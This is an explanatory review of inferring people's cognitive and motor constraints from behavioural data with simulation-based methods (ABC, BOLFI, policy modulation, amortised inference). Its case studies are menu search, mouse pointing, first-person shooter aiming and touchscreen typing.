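Kangasrääsiö and colleagues instead inferred the constraints from the same experiment, in which 21 paid participants had to click a named command as quickly as possible. In a tenth of the searches, the command was missing from the menu. An eye tracker had recorded the participants' gaze, but the researchers used these recordings only to check the results of the inference. They also dropped the length of the commands from the model, because the lengths were too similar to be informative.

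Their method was approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). Psychonomic Society's *The ABC in #BayesInPsych* describes its simplest form, the rejection algorithm. For the menu model, the algorithm would work like this:

1. Draw a candidate value from the prior, say a fixation duration of 300 milliseconds.
2. Train a simulated user with that fixation duration until the policy is close to optimal.
3. Have the simulated user search many menus, and record the completion times.
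4. Calculate the discrepancy, a number that measures how much the simulated times differ from the real ones.
5. Keep the candidate if the discrepancy is at most some threshold ε. Otherwise discard it.

After many rounds, the surviving candidates are a sample from an approximate posterior. The algorithm replaces the likelihood with P(d ≤ ε | θ), the probability that a simulated user with constraints θ produces data whose discrepancy d from the real data is at most ε. *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Jokinen and colleagues, 2019) shows that this probability equals the likelihood if ε is zero and the discrepancy is zero only for identical datasets. In practice, two sets of completion times are almost never identical, so ε has to be larger. If it is too large, nearly every candidate survives and the posterior looks like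 the prior.

For the discrepancy, Kangasrääsiö and colleagues compared the mean m and standard deviation s of the completion times, in milliseconds:

d = 10⁻⁶ × [(m_obs − m_sim)² + |s_obs − s_sim|]

The mean matters far more than the standard deviation because only the difference in means is squared. An error of 300 milliseconds in the standard deviation counts about as much as an error of 17 milliseconds in the mean.

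The rejection algorithm would have been too slow, because each candidate took about six hours to evaluate. If it accepted one candidate in a hundred, getting 1,000 accepted candidates would take 600,000 hours, or about 68 years on one processor.

Kangasrääsiö and colleagues therefore used BOLFI (Bayesian optimisation for likelihood-free inference), which Michael Gutmann and Jukka Corander had published in 2016. BOLFI fits a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to the discrepancies calculated so far. The model predicts the discrepancy μ(θ) for any candidate θ, including untried ones, and gives the uncertainty s(θ) of each prediction. The uncertainty is small near candidates the program has already tried.

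The program then picks the candidate with the lowest value of μ(θ) − s(θ). Suppose the predicted discrepancy is 2 ± 0.5 for a fixation duration of 250 milliseconds and 4 ± 3 for 450 milliseconds. The lower bounds are 1.5 and 1, so the program tries 450 next because the prediction there is so uncertain. If the result is poor, the uncertainty there shrinks and the search returns to 250. When the budget runs out, the Gaussian process gives the probability that a simulation at any θ would have a discrepancy below ε. Multiplying this probability by the prior gives the approximate posterior.

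BOLFI needed only a few hundred simulations. The fits to the whole group used 100 to 600 candidates and took 16 to 37 hours on 40 to 100 processors. BOLFI saves simulations by assuming that similar candidates have similar discrepancies. This assumption may fail where a small change in a constraint switches the best policy, and the Gaussian process will then tend to smooth over the resulting jump in discrepancy.

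### A good average that hid a bad prediction

Kangasrääsiö and colleagues first inferred only the fixation duration, with a prior centred on 300 milliseconds. The most probable value was 244 milliseconds, well below the 400 that Chen and colleagues had used. Changing the duration from 400 to 244 milliseconds lowered the model's predicted average completion time from 1.49 seconds to 0.93, almost exactly the observed 0.92.

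That match is weak evidence for the model, because the fit was designed to match the average completion time and shortening every fixation easily shortens every search. The eye-tracking data are a better test. Participants' fixations lasted 230 milliseconds on average when the target was missing and 420 milliseconds when it was present. The inferred value is about right for menus without the target, but the old value of 400 milliseconds is closer for menus with it.

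The average also hid a large error for menus without the target. When Kangasrääsiö and colleagues looked at the two kinds of menu separately, the predicted times for these menus were four to six times too long. These menus made up only a tenth of the data, so an error of 1.5 seconds on them shifts the overall average by only 0.15 seconds, and slightly short predictions for the other menus can cancel that out.

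The search strategies were also hard to reproduce. Chen and colleagues' simulated user had learned to look at the first command and then jump to the fifth, where the second group starts. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues trained the same model three times, and none of the runs reproduced participants' marked efficiency when the target was in fifth place. The strategies also varied when they used the inferred fixation duration. One difference was that Chen and colleagues had trained on a fixed set of 10,000 menus, whereas the new version generated a new menu for every search and so had more situations to learn. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues suspected that some strategies performed almost equally well. They reported only the results they could repeat reliably, which excluded the detailed strategies.

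### Three additions to the model

To find out what the model lacked, Kangasrääsiö and colleagues changed the discrepancy so that it compared menus with and without the target separately. They then added three mechanisms one at a time, each suggested by a mismatch they had noticed:

- **Selection delay.** Fixations were longer when the target was present, perhaps because the last one included confirming the target and clicking on it. Selecting a command now took extra time.
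- **Recall.** Some participants needed only one fixation to decide that the target was missing, presumably because they remembered the menu from earlier trials. The first fixation now revealed the whole menu with some probability.
- **Peripheral vision.** The original model needed more fixations than people did. The commands directly above and below the fixated one were close enough to the centre of gaze for people to read them, so the user could now judge their relevance as well, again with some probability.

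The table shows the most probable estimates and the resulting predictions. Each row includes the mechanisms from the rows above it. In each pair of numbers, the first is for menus without the target.

| Model | Fixation duration | Other estimates | Completion time (ms) | Fixations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 210 ms | none | 1500 / 770 | 6.0 / 3.1 |
| With selection delay | 170 ms | delay 320 ms | 1300 / 1000 | nearly unchanged |
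| With recall | 290 ms | delay 300 ms, recall 87% | 570 / 980 | 1.8 / 2.1 |
| With peripheral vision | 280 ms | delay 290 ms, recall 69%, peripheral vision 93% | 640 / 1000 | 2.0 / 2.2 |
| Participants | 230 / 420 ms | | 490 / 970 | 1.9 / 2.2 |

Adding recall made by far the biggest difference. It more than halved the predicted time for menus without the target and brought the predicted number of fixations close to the observed number. The fixation result is more impressive because the fit did not use fixation counts. However, Kangasrääsiö and colleagues had already seen the eye-tracking data when they decided which mechanisms to add, so the counts are not a fully independent test. The case for peripheral vision is weaker, because adding it made the predicted average completion times slightly less accurate, although it brought their spread closer to the data.

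Adding peripheral vision to the model also lowered the estimate of recall from 87% to 69%, even though the participants and their completion times were the same. A user who can read three commands at a glance finishes quickly without remembering the menu, so the model can explain the fast searches with less recall. The estimated fixation duration also varied between 170 and 290 milliseconds across versions of the model. A designer could not take 69% as the true rate at which people remember a menu, because adding another plausible mechanism might lower the estimate again.

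### The careful user

Kangasrääsiö and colleagues also fitted the full model to individuals. From the eleven participants with at least 15 searches of each kind, they chose five who ranged from typical to very unusual. They held fixation duration and selection delay at the group's values and estimated the other two parameters for each person. The estimates ranged from 54% to 76% for recall and from 87% to 96% for peripheral vision. They centred the priors on the group's estimates, which will have pulled the individual estimates somewhat closer together.

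They compared the individual models with the group model on four quantities: completion time and number of fixations for each of the two kinds of menu. For most of the five users, the individual model was more accurate on at least three. Better accuracy on completion time is expected because the individual models were fitted to it. But only two of the quantities are completion times, so at least one of the three must be a fixation count, which suggests that the individual estimates captured something real about how these people searched.

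The model did not explain the behaviour of S8, the participant furthest from the average. S8 made 3.1 fixations on average when the target was missing and 2.7 when it was present. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues suggest that S8 may have been unusually careful before declaring that a target was missing. The model cannot represent this, because it uses the same penalty for a wrong answer for everyone. The fit gave S8 the lowest recall and the poorest peripheral vision of the five. If S8 was simply being careful, these estimates reflect a strategy rather than a limit, which is the error that Howes and colleagues warned about in the two-response experiments.

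### What a completion time can reveal

Completion times are an extreme case of a common problem, in which the analyst sees only a summary of what someone did. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, give the example of Alice, who chooses her route to work partly for the scenery. Could someone who knows only how long her commute takes work out what scenery she likes? In principle they could, by adding up every route she might have taken:

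p(summary | θ) = Σ p(summary | path) × p(path | θ), summed over all possible paths

Like the sum over percepts, this is feasible only for small problems. It takes less computation to simulate journeys with the optimal policy for θ and count how many match the observed one. For example, if 30 of 1,000 simulated journeys take 12 steps, the likelihood of an observed 12-step journey is about 0.03. This method fails when no simulated journey matches exactly, as usually happens with times measured in milliseconds. ABC avoids this problem by accepting approximate matches.

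Kangasrääsiö and Kaski tested all three methods on simulated travellers who crossed a square grid from the edge to the centre, over two or three types of terrain with different penalties. The methods had to infer the penalties from only the starting square and the number of steps. In this kind of test, called parameter recovery, the analyst knows the true values and can check whether the method finds them. In 30 repetitions on small grids, the three methods were about equally accurate, and all did better than random guesses. An earlier workshop paper, *Modelling Human Decision-making based on Aggregate Observation Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017), had reported that the approximate method did better than the exact one, but the difference was not significant in the fuller comparison. In one example, the data narrowly constrained the ratio of two penalties but left their overall size uncertain,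 which a single best estimate would not have shown.

They then applied ABC to a version of the menu model and the real completion times. The most probable values were 260 milliseconds for the fixation duration, 80% for recall, and only 50 milliseconds for the selection delay, which had been about 300 in the earlier fits. The posterior shows that quite different combinations of values fit about equally well, because a shorter selection delay or better recall can offset the time added by longer fixations. This helps explain how the delay could change so much. The predicted completion times were within 40 milliseconds of the real ones for both kinds of menu. However, when the target was present, the simulated user made 3.1 eye movements on average, compared with 2.2 for the participants.

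In the 2019 paper, Kangasrääsiö and colleagues compared BOLFI with three other ways of fitting a slightly simplified model. Grid search tries evenly spaced values. Nelder–Mead, a standard optimisation routine, moves step by step towards a better fit. Bayesian optimisation uses a Gaussian process to find the lowest discrepancy, as BOLFI does, but without a prior on the constraints. The researchers gave each method around 700 hours of processor time, fitting the model to ten of the participants and testing it on nine others.

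| Method | Fixation duration | Selection delay | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 260 ms | 150 ms | 61% |
| Nelder–Mead | 220 ms | 290 ms | 51% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 150 ms | 430 ms | 22% |
| ABC | 220 ms | 290 ms | 58% |

None of the methods had properly converged, so some of the disagreement would probably disappear with more computation. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to the prior. Without it, the estimated fixation duration was 150 milliseconds, which is implausibly short, since earlier research puts the average between 225 and 400. The prior raised that estimate to 220 milliseconds, and the other estimates shifted to compensate, with recall rising from 22% to 58%.

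Using outside knowledge of fixations this way is sensible. The prior on recall is harder to defend. It was centred on about 69%, the estimate from the 2017 fit to the same experiment, so the analysis to some extent used the same data twice.

The 2019 paper also gives posteriors for seven individuals. Three closely resembled the group. Two had a short selection delay and somewhat long fixations, while another had a very long delay and very short fixations. These differences may be real, but they could also be partly an artefact, because the trade-off between selection delay and fixation duration is the hardest to resolve from completion times. Eye-tracking data could settle the question because they directly measure how long each person's fixations last.

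### When ABC is worth the wait

Because ABC needs only simulated data, researchers can change a model without much extra work. For instance, adding recall to the menu model required only a small change to the simulator and a prior for the new parameter. BOLFI is available in ELFI, a free software library, so researchers do not have to program it themselves.

The main drawback is that the model has to be fitted again for every new person. Each fit in the 2017 study took 22 hours on 60 processors, so fitting 200 people one after another would take six months. Fitting time varies greatly between models, though. Researchers have fitted a reinforcement-learning model of how people switch between tasks to each of 211 participants, taking about an hour and a half per person.

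*Encoder-Decoder Neural Architectures for Fast Amortized Inference of Cognitive Process Models* (2020) argues that such methods are slow mainly because they need many simulations for each candidate. It proposes amortised inference, in which a neural network is trained once on simulated users and can then analyse new data almost immediately. Training usually takes far more simulated users than the few hundred that BOLFI needs, so ABC still makes sense for fitting a slow model to one dataset or a handful of people. With many users, the time saved on each one soon exceeds the time spent on training, and researchers have since used such a network to refit the menu data. Software that adapts to someone during a menu search needs a similarly fast method, because an estimate that takes a day would arrive too late.

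## Mouse pointing: inferred constraints compared with measured ones

Nobody had measured how well each participant in the menu experiment remembered the menu, so the estimates of recall could not be checked independently. In *Speeding up Inference with User Simulators through Policy Modulation*, Moon, Do and colleagues (2022) inferred the mouse-pointing constraints of 20 people from recordings of them clicking on targets. Separate experiments had measured three of these constraints in the same people, so the inferred values can be compared with the measured ones.

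### Aiming at a moving target

The simulated user comes from *A Simulation Model of Intermittently Controlled Point-and-Click Behaviour* (Do, Chang and Lee, 2021). A circle with a radius of 9 to 24 millimetres appears on the screen. It either stays still or moves in a straight line at up to half a metre per second, bouncing off the edges. The user has to move the cursor into the circle and click.

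Every tenth of a second, the user replaces their movement plan with a new one. They choose whether to click and how far ahead to plan (the planning horizon, from 0.1 to 2.5 seconds). They then predict where the target will be at the end of that horizon and work out the smoothest movement that would put the cursor there at that moment, travelling at the same speed as the target.

Three kinds of noise limit what the user can do. Visual noise affects the user's judgement of speed: they see exactly where the target is, but with the standard settings they typically misjudge how fast it is moving by about 15%. Motor noise makes the hand move faster or slower than planned, typically by 20%, so the absolute error is larger in fast movements. Clock noise affects the click. The user has to press the button while the cursor is over the target, and the timing of the press varies from one attempt to the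 next. (Papers call this constraint the precision of the internal clock, although a higher value means less precise timing.)

These limits interact with the planning horizon. Suppose a target moves at 0.30 metres per second and the user judges its speed to be 0.345. Making the plan takes 0.1 seconds, so with a horizon of one second, the user must predict 1.1 seconds ahead and will aim about 5 centimetres too far. With a horizon of 0.2 seconds, the error is about 1.4 centimetres. The simulated user learned to plan far ahead at first and then shorten the horizon, especially just before the click.

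The simulated user earns 14 points for a successful click, loses 1 for a miss, and also loses points for accelerating its hand. Do and colleagues trained its policy on four million clicks, which took about six days on a desktop computer. They took the constraints from earlier studies and compared the simulated user with 16 people who had done the same task in another experiment. The simulated user took 0.84 seconds per target and missed 31% of the time, compared with 0.89 seconds and 38% for the people. The model did not reproduce the differences between individuals, because it simulated only an average user.

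When Do and colleagues removed the visual noise and trained a new policy, the simulated user missed less often (22% of the time) but took longer (1.08 seconds). They suggest that careful tracking was now worth the effort because it made the click much easier. A slow user may therefore have better vision than a fast one. Removing the motor noise instead made the user faster and more accurate.

### One policy for every simulated user

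Training one simulated user takes six days, so trying 100 candidates would take 600 days on the same computer. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues used at least that many when fitting the menu model to a whole group.

Moon, Do and colleagues avoided this by training a single policy for all users, a technique they call policy modulation. Their policy network takes in both the constraints θ and the state of the task, so it estimates Q(s, a, θ) instead of Q(s, a). A second network takes the constraints as input and adjusts the first network's internal calculations. During training, the simulated users have different constraints, and the network learns how the best action depends on them. It might learn, for example, that a user who judges speed poorly should plan less far ahead.

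After that, the analyst can simulate a new user by entering different constraints, with no further training. According to the 2022 paper, this cut the computation from thousands of hours to a few, less than a thousandth of what earlier methods needed. The same technique can cover differences in reward, such as how much a user cares about speed compared with accuracy.

The policy has to be close to optimal for every combination of constraints. If the network had learned a poor strategy for users with very unsteady hands, for example, it would simulate those users wrongly, and a real user with unsteady hands might look more like a simulated user with a different constraint. A flat reward curve at the end of training does not rule this out, because the curve averages over all the simulated users.

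Policy modulation removes the need for training during the search, but the 2022 paper still used ABC, which has to simulate many candidates for each person. Fitting the 20 participants took 30 hours, or an hour and a half each.

### Training a network to do the inference

Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee, in *Amortized Inference with User Simulations* (2023), removed the search as well. Their method, amortised inference, does nearly all the computing before the analyst looks at any real user. They also added a fourth constraint, the longest planning horizon a user can manage, which Do and colleagues had fixed at 2.5 seconds for everyone. For pointing, the method works like this:

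1. Draw a set of constraints from the prior. Moon and colleagues drew about 262,000 sets.
2. Simulate a user with those constraints, using the modulated policy. Each simulated user made 32 clicks, for a total of about 8 million.
3. Pass the clicks through an encoder, a neural network that condenses them into a short list of numbers. The encoder receives the result and duration of each attempt, the starting positions, and the paths of the cursor and target. It can handle any number of attempts, in any order.
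4. Train the encoder together with an invertible network, which learns how the constraints relate to the encoded clicks.
5. Encode the clicks of a real user and run the invertible network backwards to draw a sample from the posterior.

The method uses an invertible network because a posterior can have almost any shape. It may be lopsided, or have two peaks if two quite different users would behave in the same way. Such a distribution is hard to write down, but stretching and bending a simple one can produce it. The network learns a reversible transformation between the constraints θ and a list of numbers z that follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To sample the posterior, the program draws z from this bell curve and transforms it back into θ.

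*Supplementary Material for "Amortized Inference with User Simulations"* describes how each layer stays reversible. The layer splits its input into two halves, u₁ and u₂, and changes the first half using numbers calculated from the second:

v₁ = u₁ × exp(A(u₂, y)) + B(u₂, y)

Here y stands for the encoded clicks, and A and B are ordinary neural networks. Suppose their outputs make the layer double u₁ and add 1, so that 3 becomes 7. To undo this, the program subtracts 1 and halves the result. It can find these numbers by calculating A and B again, because u₂ has not changed yet. The layer then changes u₂ in the same way, using v₁. Neither A nor B has to be reversible, so they can be as complicated as necessary. Moon and colleagues stacked five such steps.

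Training adjusts the networks to minimise the average, over simulated users, of

½‖z‖² − log |det J|

where z is what the network produces from the user's true constraints and encoded clicks, and J is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to the constraints. The first term is small when z is close to zero, where the bell curve is highest. On its own, it would reward a network that turned every θ into zero, which would be useless because nobody could recover θ from it. The second term prevents this. The determinant measures how much the transformation stretches or shrinks a small region of constraints, and the loss becomes very large if the network shrinks everything to a point.

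A case with one constraint shows what the two terms do together. Suppose that among simulated users who click in a certain way, clock noise has mean m and standard deviation s. Let the network be as simple as possible, with z = (θ − a)/b, where a and b are the numbers it has to learn. The average loss is then

(s² + (m − a)²) / (2b²) + log b

The first part is smallest when a = m. As b grows, the first part shrinks and the second part increases, and setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = s. Running the network backwards turns each z into m + sz, so the sample has the right mean and spread. The network has learned both the best estimate and its uncertainty using only simulated users whose constraints were known, without anyone having to calculate a likelihood.

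For each real user, Moon and colleagues drew 1,000 values of z and took the peak of the resulting distribution as their estimate. This took 125 milliseconds per person, or 2.5 seconds for all 20, compared with 30 hours for ABC. However, simulating the clicks had taken 7 hours and training the networks about 30. The total of 37 hours is more than ABC needed for the same 20 people. At an hour and a half per person, amortised inference starts to save time after about 25 people, if the computers are comparable. (Both methods also need the modulated policy.)

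### How well the estimates matched the measurements

Moon and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated users with known constraints and on the 20 participants. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the estimates that the true or measured values explain. A value of 1 would be a perfect match. The last column shows the 2022 paper's results with ABC.

| Constraint | Simulated users, amortised | Participants, amortised | Participants, ABC |
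|---|---|---|---|
| Visual noise | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Motor noise | 0.38 | 0.37 | failed |
| Clock noise | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Longest planning horizon | 0.96 | not measured | not estimated |

The result for clock noise is the most encouraging. The networks were trained without data from real users or measured abilities, yet their estimates explain most of what can be expected, given that the method reaches only 0.67 on simulated users. ABC did equally well. This is good evidence that the model's clock noise corresponds to a real ability that people also use in a different task.

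An R² of this kind shows whether the method puts people in roughly the right order and spaces them sensibly, but it would not reveal whether the method had doubled everyone's noise estimate. There is some separate evidence about the scale of the estimates. When Moon and colleagues pooled the participants' data, the average measured values fell well within the probable region of the posterior.

The result for visual noise is harder to interpret, because R² fell from 0.94 for simulated users to 0.23 for real ones. The simulated result shows that clicks would reveal people's visual noise clearly if people behaved as the model assumes, so the drop does not mean that pointing data contain too little information about vision in principle. The network is also not especially sensitive to unfamiliar targets. When Moon and colleagues trained it on half of the target sizes and speeds and tested it on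 the other half, R² for visual noise stayed at 0.93, although for motor noise it fell from 0.41 to 0.29.

Some of the drop may come from the measurements. A separate test of speed perception has its own errors, and it may not measure exactly the ability people use when they chase a target with a mouse. But ABC reached 0.50 against the same measurements, so they alone can't explain a result as low as 0.23.

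Real people may also differ less from each other than the simulated users, whose visual noise varied sixfold, and the same estimation error matters more when people are similar. But this seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it would require the participants' spread to be only about a seventh of the simulated users'.

Chance is a more serious possibility. With 20 participants, and treating R² as a squared correlation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.23 runs from almost 0 to about 0.58. That includes ABC's 0.50, so we can't tell from these data whether ABC is better at estimating visual noise. Also, only the amortised analysis estimated the longest planning horizon. In the model, the error in aiming depends on both the misjudged speed and the horizon. If a person doesn't quite fit the model, the amortised analysis might therefore attribute to the horizon some of the variation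 that ABC attributed to vision.

The remaining explanation is that the model is wrong in some way that matters for vision. Do and colleagues acknowledge that they had not separately tested several of its assumptions, including that users see the target's position without error. A participant who saw the position poorly could look like one who misjudged the speed. The results so far don't show how much of the drop is due to this.

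For motor noise, there is almost no drop, but only because the method was already poor at recovering it from simulated users. The supplementary material shows that the clicks contained more information about motor noise than the method recovered. Moon and colleagues also trained a simpler network that returns a single estimate instead of a posterior, and its R² for motor noise on simulated users was 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the invertible network. Either the invertible network or the way they took an estimate from it lost some of the information. One possible reason is that they trained the simpler network to minimise squared error, which R² is based on, whereas the peak of a wide posterior can be far from the value with the smallest expected error.

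Moon and colleagues also used trials they had set aside to compare the model's predictions from each participant's measured abilities with those from the inferred constraints. They compared predictions of completion time, click position and the distance the cursor travelled, using three measures of error for each. The inferred constraints did better on seven of the nine measures. The largest difference was in click position, where the average was off by half a target radius with the measured abilities and by almost nothing with the inferred constraints. The measured abilities did better on two measures of completion time, including the average, which was off by 11 milliseconds compared with 43 for the inferred constraints.

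Inferred abilities predict behaviour better than measured ones because they are chosen to make the model's output match the person's behaviour, and the chosen values can compensate for the model's mistakes. Good predictions are therefore weaker evidence about a person's abilities than agreement with an independent measurement.

### What happens when the model leaves out the eyes

*Modeling Visually-Guided Aim-and-Shoot Behavior in First-Person Shooters* (Yoon, Moon and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of inferred constraints that compensate for a mechanism the model lacks. In a shooter game, the player aims by turning the view with the mouse, so every hand movement also moves the target on the screen. Yoon and colleagues built a model that includes eye movements and blurred vision away from the centre of gaze. They compared it with an adapted version of the 2021 pointing model, in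 which the player always sees the target's position exactly. They used amortised inference to fit both models to 20 players, half of them professionals.

The adapted model gave an average clock noise of 0.30, well above the 0.07 to 0.20 that earlier studies reported. The new model gave 0.06, slightly below that range. The adapted model also found that players had more motor noise when the target was dark grey than when it was white. A grey target is harder to see, but there is no obvious reason it should make players' hands less steady. The adapted model could not represent poor vision of the target's position, and Yoon and colleagues suspect that it fitted the extra misses with higher motor noise and clock noise instead.

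Changing the colour was a useful test because it should affect vision but not motor control. An analyst can run this kind of test without measuring anyone's abilities separately. The test can't show that the estimates are right, but it can reveal that a model attributes an effect to the wrong constraint.

The choice of model also changed the conclusion about what makes professionals better. In the adapted model, amateurs had much more motor noise than professionals (0.31 against 0.18). In the new model, that difference was small and not statistically significant. The only significant difference was in how quickly the value of a hit fell with delay, which was 43% per second for professionals and 36% for amateurs. A coach who relied on the adapted model might tell amateurs to practise steadier movements, but the new model's results suggest that professionals care more about being quick. This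 interpretation is uncertain because Yoon and colleagues paid the professionals $90 and the amateurs $15, which may have affected how hard they tried.

They also trained a version of the new model's inference network without gaze data. It predicted shooting times and hit rates about as well as before, but its estimates of the players' parameters agreed only moderately with the ones based on all the data, with an average R² of 0.41. A network that received summaries instead of full movement paths, but still included the gaze, reached 0.73. An eye tracker is therefore probably unnecessary for predicting scores alone, but it matters a lot for understanding why a player misses.

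Improving a model in this way is slow with amortised inference, because the networks are specific to the model and have to be retrained when it changes. For the shooter model, generating the simulated data took about 120 hours and training took another 45. A network trained on many variants of a model, such as *CogFormer* (2026), would have helped Yoon and colleagues only if its training had already included eye movements.

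### Back to the menu data

Moon and colleagues also used amortised inference to refit the menu model from the previous section. For each of 18 participants, they used the same four numbers as the earlier ABC fit: the mean and standard deviation of completion times, with and without the target. Simulating 67 million searches took an hour and a half, and training the network took about 10 hours. Estimating the constraints then took about 10 milliseconds, compared with 37 hours for the ABC fit to the group.

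Unlike in the pointing study, the preparation here took less time than a single ABC fit, even though it ran on one workstation. Much of this speed came from policy modulation.

On simulated users, R² was 0.74 for fixation duration, 0.87 for selection delay and 0.82 for recall, but only 0.33 for peripheral vision. The simpler network that returns a single estimate did hardly better on peripheral vision, at 0.36, so the problem, unlike with motor noise, probably lies in the data. As in the earlier fits, good recall can explain a fast search as well as good peripheral vision can. A user who remembers the whole menu after the first fixation doesn't need peripheral vision, so it can't be inferred from their searches.

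The estimates for the real participants may be less accurate than these figures indicate. The network learned from averages over 256 searches per simulated user, but each participant contributed only about 150. If a tenth of those searches had no target, as in the experiment overall, two of the four numbers for each participant were based on only about 15 searches.

No one had measured these constraints separately, so Moon and colleagues could only test the predictions. They compared predicted and observed completion times and numbers of fixations, with and without the target, again using three measures of error for each. A single set of constraints for the whole group predicted about as well as the ABC fit. Fitting each person individually predicted better than the ABC fit on 11 of the 12 comparisons.

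The exception was the average completion time when the target was missing, where the individual fits were off by 187 milliseconds and the ABC fit by 66. This is a large error for searches that took participants only about half a second, and it is surprising because that average is one of the four numbers the network receives.

A likely reason is that the two methods respond differently when no simulated user behaves like the real one. ABC searches for the constraints that bring the simulated averages as close as possible to the observed ones. An amortised network has learned only which constraints go with simulated users' behaviour. If the model can't produce a real person's combination of four numbers, the network still returns an estimate, but nothing in its training ensures that the estimate reproduces those numbers closely. The analyst can check this only by simulating a user with the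 estimated constraints and comparing the result with the data, as Moon and colleagues did.

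## Touchscreen typing: inference for a thousand users

The menu and mouse studies had only about 20 participants each. In their third case, Moon and colleagues fitted a model of touchscreen typing to 1,057 people who had copied sentences on mobile devices in an online study. The trained network did this in about 20 seconds, whereas ABC would have taken 66 days at the hour and a half per person it needed for mouse pointing.

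### One pair of eyes for two jobs

The typing model comes from *Touchscreen Typing As Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Acharya and colleagues, 2021). The simulated user copies a sentence with one finger. Finger movements are imprecise and a touchscreen has no key edges to feel, so the user has to watch the keyboard. They also have to look up at the text now and then to catch errors, and sharp vision covers too small an area to do both at once.

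The model has a supervisor that directs three other parts. One moves the finger and estimates its position, an estimate that becomes less certain while the eyes are elsewhere. Another moves the eyes. The third tracks the probability that the text contains an error, which is zero after a check finds no errors and rises as the user continues typing. The supervisor uses the expected rewards of pointing and proofreading, both learned in training, to decide where to look and how fast to move the finger. It receives its own reward at the end of the sentence, with penalties for the time taken and the errors left in the text.

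The simulated user learned its proofreading habits from these rewards. When Jokinen and colleagues added autocorrect that fixed 90% of slips onto neighbouring keys, the simulated user learned to type faster and check the text less often.

### Three numbers for each typist

Moon and colleagues inferred three parameters. One is the probability of noticing an error from the finger's movement alone, without looking at the text. The other two describe a trade-off between the time x that a finger movement takes and the spread y of the points where the finger lands:

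(y − y₀)^(1−α) × (x − x₀)^α = k

Here x₀ and y₀ are the smallest possible time and spread. The parameter k stands for motor resources, and a lower k means a finger that is faster at the same accuracy. The speed–accuracy bias α determines how much extra time a user needs to be more precise. To halve the amount by which spread exceeds y₀, a user has to multiply the amount by which time exceeds x₀ by 2^((1−α)/α). This factor is 1.6 for α = 0.6, the value in earlier research, and 2.8 for α = 0.4.

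The network learned from 66,000 simulated typists, who each typed 16 sentences. Simulating them took 14 hours and training took 15. For each sentence, the network received the typing speed, error rate, number of backspaces, keystrokes per character and text length, but no eye-movement data. On 100 simulated typists, R² was 0.82 for noticing errors, 0.71 for the speed–accuracy bias and 0.96 for motor resources.

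The real typists came from a dataset of 37,000 volunteers. Moon and colleagues kept English speakers who typed with one finger on a standard QWERTY layout without word suggestions or similar aids. The selected typists were 28 years old on average.

### What a correlation with age shows

Older typists tended to have a higher k, and so fewer motor resources, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.18), with age accounting for about 3% of the variation in k. A study of 20 people would probably have missed the correlation, since it would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant in a sample that small.

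Women had a lower k than men, by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Age doesn't explain this difference, because k rose with age and the women were almost five years older on average.

The raw data already show that older people type more slowly. *CRTypist* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a later typing model, reports that average speed in the same online study fell from 34 words per minute at ages 10 to 19 to 22 at ages 50 to 59. The inference attributes this slowdown to finger accuracy, not to the ability to notice errors (p = 0.58) or the speed–accuracy bias (p = 0.09). That explanation is only as reliable as the model, because k exists only within it and nobody measured how accurately these people could move their fingers.

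Other explanations are possible. The model assumes that users know where every key is, so it would probably infer poor finger control for someone who has to hunt for letters. The network also isn't given the size of each person's keys or fingertips. If men's larger fingertips make small keys harder to hit, this could produce the sex difference without any difference in motor control. Moon and colleagues note that the age result agrees with earlier research, which makes a motor explanation more plausible. Measuring finger accuracy directly in a small subsample, as in the mouse study, would be a much stronger test.

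### Thirteen sentences are not enough for everything

Moon and colleagues also varied the number of sentences per simulated user. Recovery of motor resources levelled off at about 16 sentences, while recovery of the speed–accuracy bias needed about 128. The real users supplied 13.5 on average, which is nearly enough to recover motor resources but only about a tenth of what the speed–accuracy bias requires.

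A likely reason for the gap is that k affects the speed or accuracy of every movement, whereas α is visible only in how accuracy changes with speed. Someone who always types at about the same speed therefore reveals little about α. Noise in individual estimates weakens any correlation with age, so the missing correlation for α is poor evidence that age has no effect on it. Age may appear related to k but not to α partly because k is easier to estimate from these data.

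When the data provide little information about a parameter, the prior has more influence on the estimate. Suppose the simulated users in training have an average α of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A real user's sentences, taken alone, give an estimate of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.2. The best estimate gives the data a weight of 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2, which puts α at 0.64. With ten times as many sentences, the weight rises to 0.71 and the estimate to 0.74.

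A trained network does this weighting automatically, because training rewards average accuracy over simulated users, and the prior determines which users are simulated. With the rejection form of ABC, an analyst who changes the prior can reuse the old simulations and reweight them. A trained network has the prior built in, but the analyst can still reweight its output by giving each draw of θ a weight equal to its new prior probability divided by its old one. Reweighting can't produce values that the network never learned to return, so if the new prior calls for such values, the network must be retrained.

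To see how much this matters, Moon and colleagues trained one network on priors centred on published values and another on flat priors, then tested each network on simulated users drawn from both types of prior. The table gives R² for each test.

| Parameter | Users from literature prior, network trained on same | Users from literature prior, network trained on flat | Users from flat prior, network trained on same | Users from flat prior, network trained on literature |
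|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing errors | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Speed–accuracy bias | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Motor resources | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.31 |

A flat prior is therefore a risky default. For the speed–accuracy bias, it reduced R² from 0.71 to 0.10. Wrong assumptions about one parameter can also make the estimate of another worse. The parameter for noticing errors already had a flat published prior, yet its recovery fell from 0.82 to 0.64 when the other priors changed.

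The size of the drop for α is puzzling, though. The literature prior for α was a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.3, cut off at 0.4 and 0.9. Its lowest density was 61% of its highest, so it was already almost flat, and flattening it over the same range should have changed little. Perhaps the flat prior covered a wider range, or one of the networks trained badly. According to the *Supplementary Material*, the largest losses from a mismatched prior in the menu and mouse models were below 0.2.

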